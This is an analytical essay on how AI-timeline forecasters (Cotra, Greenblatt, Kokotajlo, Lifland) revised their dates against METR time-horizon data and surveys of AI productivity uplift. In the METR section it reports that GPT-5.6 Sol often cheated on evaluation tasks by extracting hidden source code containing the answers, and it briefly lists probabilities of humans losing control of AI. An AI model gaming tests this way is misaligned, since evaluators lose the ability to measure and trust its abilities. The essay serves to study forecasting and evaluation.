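Cotra's yearly growth factor was too low by a factor of three. Her cautious adjustment contributed a factor of 1.3, her choice of an easy task 1.8, and the remaining inputs another 1.3, partly because she left out the growing length of training runs. All three errors lowered her estimate, so they compounded. If she had overestimated the remaining inputs by 1.3 instead, that error would have cancelled the effect of her caution.

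A forecaster can easily overlook this when she sets each input separately. If five growth factors are each 10% too low, their product is 41% too low, though no single choice looks unreasonable. In Cotra's model, the anchors were much less of a problem because some were too high and others too low. Keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the date.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. With a distribution, Cotra could have expressed her doubts about the 68% figure by allowing for both slower and faster progress, and her model would have given more probability to early dates.

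Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. A year later, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version in 2025, the date moved to 2030. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Cotra's 2022 revision removed a little over half of her original error.

### A time-horizon forecast that lasted seven weeks

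In January 2026, Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025 before making new ones. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, forecasting about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. Her latest benchmark errors were therefore no reason to forecast faster progress on benchmarks.

Cotra adjusted her forecast for METR's time horizon upward anyway, because the trend seemed to have changed. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

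How far Cotra should have adjusted her forecast depended on which recent growth rate she used. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, well below the long-run trend of seven months. A year of growth at that rate would raise Opus 4.5's time horizon to about 31 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated growth of about ten times a year, which would raise it to 48 hours. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra had moved between a fifth and a half of the way from the old trend to the new one.

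A partial correction of this size was defensible, because the faster growth had lasted about a year and could have been temporary. *METR Time Horizons* itself predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of AI companies' computing budgets.

In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra had other evidence that the model was much better. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. On March 5, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

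She made this revision partly in response to the new model and partly to correct the pace further. Her January median implied a doubling about every five months, which would take the 12-hour estimate to about 50 hours by the end of the year. To reach 100 hours, she also had to shorten the doubling time to about three and a half months.

### What METR has measured since

By the summer, METR could no longer measure the horizon well enough to score either forecast. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on the tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

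| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

Cotra's January forecast looks too high if the figure in the first row is right, and even her March guess looks too low if the figure in the third is. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

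The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. If the working week in Faisal's summary of it means 40 hours, the time horizon it reports is well above Cotra's January median and at her 80th percentile. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 52 hours by December 31. On this measure, her January correction was in the right direction but too small, while her March guess of more than 100 hours may turn out too high.

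Neither conclusion is firm. METR's new set includes more open-ended tasks than the set Cotra's forecast was based on, and most of the figures for how long its tasks take people are estimates. Given the margin of error ErnestScribbler found, the 40-hour figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The year has not ended, and Cotra has not yet published a final score.

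### Ten tasks in five fields

Cotra's January post also named ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. In August she assessed all ten with the help of two AI models.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
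| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

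Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, the two game categories were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track.

That figure depends on some generous scoring. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. At an even pace, it would have completed about three by mid-August. It had completed four, a third more than expected, if the visual novel and the mathematics paper are counted, but only two without them. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by then, but several people told Cotra that AI could not yet explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided.

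The differences between fields matter more than the average. Raising every forecast by 40% would have helped in mathematics, but there was no sign in August that it would help with weddings. Cotra thought the wedding would expose AI agents' lapses in reliability and judgment. METR's November results show a similar split. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. Still, Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

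### Probabilities of extreme outcomes

In the same January post, Cotra gave probabilities for four extreme outcomes by the end of 2026:

- 10% that AI could almost fully automate AI research and development, so that the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace.
- 5% that a single AI system could outperform the world's leading expert in any field.
- 2.5% that AI systems could survive and keep growing in number without people.
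- 0.5% that people would irrecoverably lose control of some group of AI systems.

Several other forecasters, including some who generally expect faster progress than Cotra does, told her that the 10% seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she wrote that it felt about right again, and she left it unchanged even though she had seen faster progress than she expected.

In her August post, she explained why she saw no need to raise these probabilities mechanically. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Automating research also takes judgment and creativity, where she thought AI was still behind human researchers. Underestimating AI on Olympiad problems is therefore weak evidence that the 10% was too low.

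Her other reason was that people she respects had thought her January forecasts too bullish. Suppose they were right and the best January estimate for automated research was 6%. If the fast start to the year then multiplied the odds by 1.75, the new estimate would be 10%. Cotra would have been right to keep her forecast at 10%, because it had been too high in January and the new evidence only raised the best estimate to match it. A forecaster who dislikes revising could abuse this reasoning by always supposing that her old number was too high. In Cotra's case, the criticism came before the new evidence, which makes it more credible.

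The approaching deadline also affects the comparison. If an event has a 10% chance of happening between mid-January and December, and is equally likely at any time, its chance falls to about 4% by mid-August if it has not happened yet. Automated research was more likely late in the year than early, so its probability should have fallen less. Still, anyone who kept it at 10% in August would in effect have become more optimistic about AI progress.

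In November, Cotra made a much larger update in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment estimated that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called this the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years and wrote that, taken naively, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Lifland and colleagues also moved their dates earlier because of the assessment.

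The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted report. If the estimate is right, it affects the same part of the calculation that went wrong in 2020. A forecaster who assumes a constant growth rate will again predict dates that are too late if AI keeps raising that rate.

### Ryan Greenblatt's larger revision

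Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research forecaster who had given Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance, raised his long-run probabilities in early 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations. That alone would not have changed his views much, because he thought some models were bound to be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He had also watched AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, when the work needed few new ideas and the results were easy and cheap to check. He had expected 50% time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's task set. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times.

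He attributes the gap to two advantages the AI has on these tasks. It can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. AI companies can also train models more easily on work that a computer can check. Neither advantage helps much with choosing a research question or interpreting an expensive experiment. He thought AI's judgment was improving considerably more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

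Greenblatt therefore only about doubled his odds of automated research by 2028, even though his estimate of the gap had been too low by a factor of five. He raised them because AI was more capable overall than he had thought, better software for directing it could get more out of existing models, and its new skills might speed up some research. He also warned against counting this speedup twice, because his timelines already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI approached full automation.

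His median date for when a leading company would rather lose its human researchers than its modern AI was early 2031, while Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. He called his numbers unstable and said he had moved somewhat towards longer timelines in the week before publishing them.

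## How the authors of AI 2027 revised their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have moved their dates in both directions since 2025 and have given reasons for most of the changes. In April 2025, they and three co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional AI company automates its coding at the start of 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario contains many dated numbers, so the authors could later measure how far reality had fallen behind it and stretch the remaining dates to match.

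### Later during 2025, earlier during 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland each publish a median date for AGI, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will exist. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their research group, AI Futures Project, has listed the medians they held up to January 2026. The last row of the table applies the change of about 1.5 years that the group reported in April.

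| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These changes are small compared with Kokotajlo's earlier ones. His median in 2018 was roughly 2070, judging by the 30% chance he then gave to human-level AI by 2040. By November 2020 it was 2030, and in December 2022 it reached 2027, where it stayed for two years.

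In 2026 the group paid more attention to an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier.

The August dates also have a different meaning, because AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would from then on assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some authors had ignored that possibility. If a government delays AI by two years, the delay won't count as an error in the forecast.

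### How a delay of under three years became seven

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. Voss (2026) repeated the story in October, writing in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. In fact, his median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and the revision moved it to December 2030. By October, he had moved it to an earlier date.

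The 2027 in these reports was the single year Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought most likely, not their median. They have added a note to *AI 2027* explaining this and saying that their medians were somewhat later. The 2034 probably came from the website for the group's newer model, where the default forecast used Lifland's assumptions. AI Futures Project complained that four newspapers had presented that forecast as Kokotajlo's view.

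Modes and medians differ because forecasts of AGI have a long tail of late dates. If the wait follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such forecasts, then

mode = median × e^(−σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. With a median wait of five years and σ = 0.8, the most likely wait is only 2.6 years. A journalist who compares an old mode with a new median would report a delay of 2.4 years even if the forecaster had changed nothing.

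In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario's overall timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 by the time they finished. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". The authors already expected reality to be slower than their story, so finding that it was slower did not by itself show that their medians were too early.

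### Repairs, new data and judgment

Some of the 2025 changes came from fixing the group's model. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long critique of it. One objection concerned a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, because 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45. The horizon must therefore pass every threshold within that time, and its starting point has little effect on the date. Ten doublings take about 29 months and 20 take about 40, so starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter delays the result by only about ten months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be 45 months.

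AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended using the model to make decisions. It compared the model to wargames, which can't predict a war precisely but still leave planners better prepared, and it recommended plans that would hold up if AGI came soon. That is a good argument for preparing for an early date, but it doesn't make the early date more likely. The group also corrected the model, and Lifland gave the corrections as one reason for moving his median from 2031 to 2033 in July. His other reason was "downlift", apparently a reference to a METR trial in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools.

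Kokotajlo first revised his dates in February 2025, after he was convinced by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real work. He suspected that he was receptive to it because gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had slowed. He revised his dates again in August after a conversation with Greenblatt, who had thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. AI had not reached it, and progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but without a large jump. Lowering the probability of a very fast 2025 once most of the year had passed was a fair response to the evidence.

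The largest change came at the end of the year, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. A significant part of the difference came from a new assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. Nobody had measured that speed-up well, so the assumption was mostly judgment. Lifland had already moved his forecast to 2035 in November, based on the new model's intermediate results.

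AI Futures Project explained its April 2026 revision in enough detail to compare the causes. After METR updated its task set and evaluated new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

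A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. The record time horizon at 80% success was then about 1.5 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours, so reaching three years of work takes 12 doublings. That takes 66 months with the old doubling time of 5.5 months and 48 with the new one of 4 months. Lowering the requirement to one year of work reduces the total to 42 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. (The group's model gives earlier dates because it allows the doublings to speed up.) METR's November doubling time of about 3.6 months suggests that Kokotajlo was right to shorten his, but shortened it slightly too little.

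### Stretching the scenario to match reality

The group's other method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster measures how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and stretches the remaining timeline to match. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

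The scenario reaches coding automation 21 months after its publication. At a pace p, it therefore takes 21/p months.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Months from April 2025 | Coding automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average over categories | 36 | April 2028 |
| 60% | August, Kokotajlo's slower alternative | 35 | March 2028 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | 32 | December 2027 |
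| 75% | August, Kokotajlo's choice | 28 | August 2027 |
| 84% | February, median over single predictions | 25 | May 2027 |
| 90% | August, top of the range | 23 | March 2027 |

The February rows all come from the same 15 predictions, yet their dates are almost a year apart. Seven were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace, so counting every prediction equally gives computing power nearly half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within categories first, because they thought the main uncertainty was what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. That choice is sensible, but it moves the date by several months.

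The average also combines very different results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, above the predicted $18 billion.

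AI 2027 predicted how quickly time horizons would grow, but a graph of the prediction that the authors shared in 2025 contained an error. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on that graph and at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory from the authors' model. Correcting the error therefore changed the measured pace of progress, relative to the prediction, more than most news about AI could have.

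Lifland and Kokotajlo then corrected the stretched dates again because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which the 65% pace measured in 2025 could not reflect. Allowing for this in their newer model moved coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028, and superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030. Mid-2028 was still earlier than either man's median for coding automation at the time, which was 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland. The method therefore implied that their dates should move earlier, although someone who had heard only the 65% figure might have concluded that they should move later.

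In August the group estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If the February score of 65% and the August score of 75% measured the same thing, progress would have sped up between them. At 65%, actual progress covered about six months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 75%, it had covered a little over 12 months of the scenario by mid-August 2026. That would mean 6.5 months of the scenario in the last 7.5 months, a pace of 87%. If that pace continued, coding would be automated in June 2027, two months earlier than if the whole scenario ran at 75%.

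The February and August scores covered different predictions. In August the group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 predictions about computing power, skipped one about the largest Chinese company's computing budget, and split its estimate of how much AI speeds up software research into a public and an internal figure. Dropping the SWE-bench miss would have raised the average, though dropping the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, may have lowered it. The group could separate a real speed-up from the effect of changing the predictions by recalculating the February score using only those it graded both times.

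The mix of predictions also matters because some have less bearing on the date than others. The group's largest error in August was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey they used. Public concern has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, so there is a good case for leaving it out when estimating a date. The group wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. Such a change would have been easier to trust if they had made it before they knew the result.

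Stretching the timeline also works only if the whole shortfall comes from slower progress. The authors now think that they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up software research when the scenario began. Starting further back than expected adds a fixed delay, which should not be stretched. At 65% of the predicted pace, progress was about three months behind the scenario at the end of 2025. If it stayed three months behind, coding automation would come in April 2027, eight months earlier than if the gap kept growing in proportion.

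A single pace also can't describe events that have not followed the scenario at all. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, China's government brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a priority, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead at the end of 2025, while the real lead was more like zero to two months.

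Todd applies a similar correction to forecasts by AI company leaders. He found that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they expected within six months would take six to 18 months, or 33% to 100% of the predicted pace. Applying that range to the 21 months in *AI 2027* would give dates from January 2027 to July 2030. Pushing back the dates of the other forecasters he checked would mostly have made their forecasts worse, because those dates were already too late.

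The scenario's predictions share so many causes that their errors count as little more than one past error, which would normally justify only a partial correction. But a half correction here would move the date back towards a scenario that its authors always considered faster than likely. Combining the stretched date with other estimates makes more sense. Kokotajlo did this in August, and he gave the stretched date so little weight that it moved his Automated Coder forecast by only one month.

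The rest of his forecast came from three ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. They gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three use the same model and depend on the same people's guesses. For example, the group assumed that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years. The group acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that fit their existing views.

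### An allowance for unknown errors

Lifland also moves his dates away from the model's output to allow for mistakes he has not found. In April 2025 the model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete and because other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later results. Unlike his 2021 discount for people who work on AI safety, this allowance did not depend on who had made the forecast.

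In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he was glad he had moved his date later than the model's, because 2030 now looked more right than December 2028. He did the same with the new model, but by less, because the group had tested it more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data could slow progress. Reducing his allowance for model errors was reasonable, because titotal and others had found some of the errors in the old model and keeping the allowance the same size would have corrected for them twice.

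His reason for thinking the allowance had worked is weaker. No company had built a superhuman coder, so he was comparing his 2025 forecast with his own newer one, which contained a similar allowance. If the allowance is a mistake, it would make both forecasts too late, and they would still agree.

Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with them, adjusted its forecasts differently. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80%, mainly because they seemed too confident. In the recalibration formula, this corresponds to a γ of about 0.73, which pulls the probabilities towards 50%, and a δ of about 0.8, which lowers them somewhat.

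Unknown errors are a good reason for a wider distribution, but they justify a later median only if the model is more likely to omit factors that slow progress than factors that speed it up. There is some reason to think so, since a real project contains many steps that a simple model omits. The group itself found that its model had left out the time needed to retrain AIs with new algorithms. But the model also omits the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, which would speed progress up. In January 2026 Lifland's date for an Automated Coder was 1.5 years later than the model's, and his date for AGI was 1.5 years earlier. A forecaster who names a missing factor lets other people look for evidence about it, which they can hardly do for a general allowance for unknown errors.

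Halstead changed both ends of the distribution for the time between an Automated Coder and AGI. He capped its length in some of the model's runs, because automated hardware research would make a very long wait unlikely. In a quarter of the runs, he also set a minimum of six months, because real research may have bottlenecks that the model lacks.

### The November update

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a guess that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in pace. From this guess, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance.

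The group uses the term Superhuman AI Researcher for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. All the authors now expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

One of their methods keeps the August model but discards every simulated future that does not match the 1.7 speed-up. The remaining runs give a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is the standard way to update a model on new evidence, but it relies on a small part of the model's range, and a result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that such a speed-up was 30% likely if it was and 4% likely if it was not. Seeing the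 speed-up would then raise the chance that the model is badly wrong to 65%. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The 1.7 is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, that range corresponds to AI-driven speed-ups of about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

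The authors calculate that the 1.7 puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Other measures are still behind, the 80% time horizon by a wide margin. It reaches about three weeks of work by the end of 2026 on a central trajectory at the scenario's speed, and about a year on a trajectory from the newer model. Judging by METR's November update, the actual 80% horizon is probably under a week. Averaging these measures into a single pace would hide the difference that matters most for the remaining dates.

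Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely agreed with METR's findings, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people have since updated too quickly. He writes that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, because a company should do that when AI makes its researchers more productive. He calculates that doubling this computing power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. That would explain about a third of a twofold acceleration and leave a factor of 1.6 for everything else, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. For computing power to have mattered about as much as AI assistance, as Tadepalli believes, it would have to have grown faster than in his example.

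His other objection is harder to answer. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and many people with late timelines doubt that such automation would quickly produce an AI that outperforms experts in every field. They expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow progress toward such an AI, and faster progress inside Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds about this. The forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher therefore deserves more confidence than the one for white-collar work.

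Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many of them were making up for updates they should have made months earlier, because AI companies had already described how fast their internal progress was.

### Whether the later dates of 2025 were an overcorrection

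A forecaster who uses all her evidence can't predict which way she will move next, so she should reverse direction often, and a reversal doesn't show that she overcorrected. Kokotajlo reversed only once in seven moves. He moved his dates later four times from February 2025 to January 2026, then earlier three times in 2026. Seven coin tosses would switch between heads and tails at most once 11% of the time. This is weak evidence that he adjusted too slowly each time, which is the opposite of overcorrecting.

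Most of the 2025 changes also didn't correct for a measured bias. Fixing the model's errors was right whichever way the dates moved, and the lack of a large jump in AI progress was real evidence. The most doubtful change was the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. That estimate caused a significant part of the three-to-five-year delay, and it is the change that METR's November assessment most directly contradicts.

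Whether the revisions made the medians more accurate depends on when AGI arrives. AI Futures Project takes a bare year to mean the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to December 2030 made his median more accurate only if AGI arrives after about September 2029, and Lifland's move from 2031 to January 2035 helped only if it arrives after about April 2033. If their November forecast is right, both men moved their medians in the wrong direction in 2025, and Lifland's allowance for unknown errors was also in the wrong direction, because a company would presumably have a superhuman coder before a Superhuman AI Researcher.

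## Adjusting reports of how much AI speeds up work

When AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research in 2025, it had to rely mostly on judgment. The easiest evidence to collect is AI users' reports of their own speed. METR has compared such reports with the time the work actually took, so forecasters have a measured bias to correct for. They still have to decide how to apply that correction to other people using much better AI.

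### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls this the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in mature open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI.

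The table converts the changes in time into uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work.

| | Time per task with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| What developers expected | 24% less | 1.32x |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| What METR measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they had just done the work. The slowdown is a poor guide to current work because it was measured with early-2025 tools and a small group who knew their code unusually well. The tendency to misjudge the effect may last longer, but it is hard to use it to correct a new report.

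Suppose an engineer now says AI makes her four times as fast, so her work takes 75% less time. The developers in the trial overstated the time they saved by 39 percentage points. Subtracting 39 points from her 75% leaves a saving of 36%, or a speedup of about 1.6x. But the developers also overstated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing her 4x by that gives about 2.7x. Both corrections fit the trial exactly, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

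### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Its estimates of the speedup from AI ranged from 1.04x to 1.2x. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the data unreliable and the estimates probably too low. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

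Suppose AI saves half of all developers 50% of their time and the other half 10%, for an average of 30%. If three quarters of the first group refuse to take part in an experiment and everyone in the second group agrees, the experiment will find an average saving of 18%.

Discounting the 1.2x because people overestimate AI's help would be a mistake, since METR got that figure by timing work, and it is more likely to be too low than too high. As alternatives to the experiment, METR (2026) proposed shorter trials (possibly with higher pay), records of how developers use AI, and more carefully worded questionnaires.

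METR (2026) published one such questionnaire, a survey of technical workers, in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of respondents' work ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. METR expects speedups to overstate gains in value. One likely reason is that people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

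In answer to identically worded questions, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found a slowdown. The respondents did different work from the trial's participants, so their 1.3x could still be right, but the trial's result is a reason to suspect that they overstated their gains too.

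### How a constant bias cancels

AI Futures Project had to decide what to do with such reports in August 2026, when it began using coding uplift, the speed-up in software work, to forecast the Automated Coder. Its simplest model assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. The subtraction matters because an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing. If uplift is u now, doubles its excess over 1 every T months, and has to reach U, the wait in months is

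T × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x therefore grew by a factor of 12, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

The group assumed that the staff were probably exaggerating. If the staff always overstate the uplift's excess over 1 by a factor of three, the true uplift rose from 1.08x to 2x, and its excess still grew by a factor of 12. Any constant factor cancels in this way, so a forecaster can use the growth rate without knowing the size of the exaggeration. If the exaggeration instead doubled over the seven months, the true excess grew sixfold, with a doubling time of 2.7 months.

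This works only if staff overstate the excess (the speedup factor minus 1) by a constant factor. Developers in METR's 2025 trial did not, because they believed the excess was 0.25 when it was −0.16, and multiplying by a positive number can't turn one into the other. If staff instead overstate the excess by a constant 0.2, the true excess rose from 0.05 to 2.8, doubling every 1.2 months. Because the true excess then grows faster than the reported one, this bias is no reason to forecast a slower trend.

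The two surveys also differ in ways unrelated to exaggeration. The 1.25x was the median answer about the model Sonnet 4.5 among people selected as top users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was the geometric mean of answers about Mythos Preview. If heavy users gained more than their colleagues, the typical uplift started below 1.25x and grew faster than the comparison suggests. If it started at 1.15x, the doubling time would be 1.6 months.

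METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing, the coarse answer options and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made AI look less capable, so not all errors in staff surveys exaggerate its effect. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to say precisely what its leaders think the speed-up is, and suggests that a third party run the surveys.

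### From two months to five

Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, not two. AI Futures Project reached that figure in two steps.

Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's long-run trend predicted, so the group first replaced its actual arrival date with the date when a model that good would have arrived on the trend. This lengthened the period from seven months to about 12.5 and the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised the doubling time to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower. With that change, the excess grew by a factor of 5.7 over the 12.5 months instead of 12, which is about the same effect as assuming that exaggeration had doubled.

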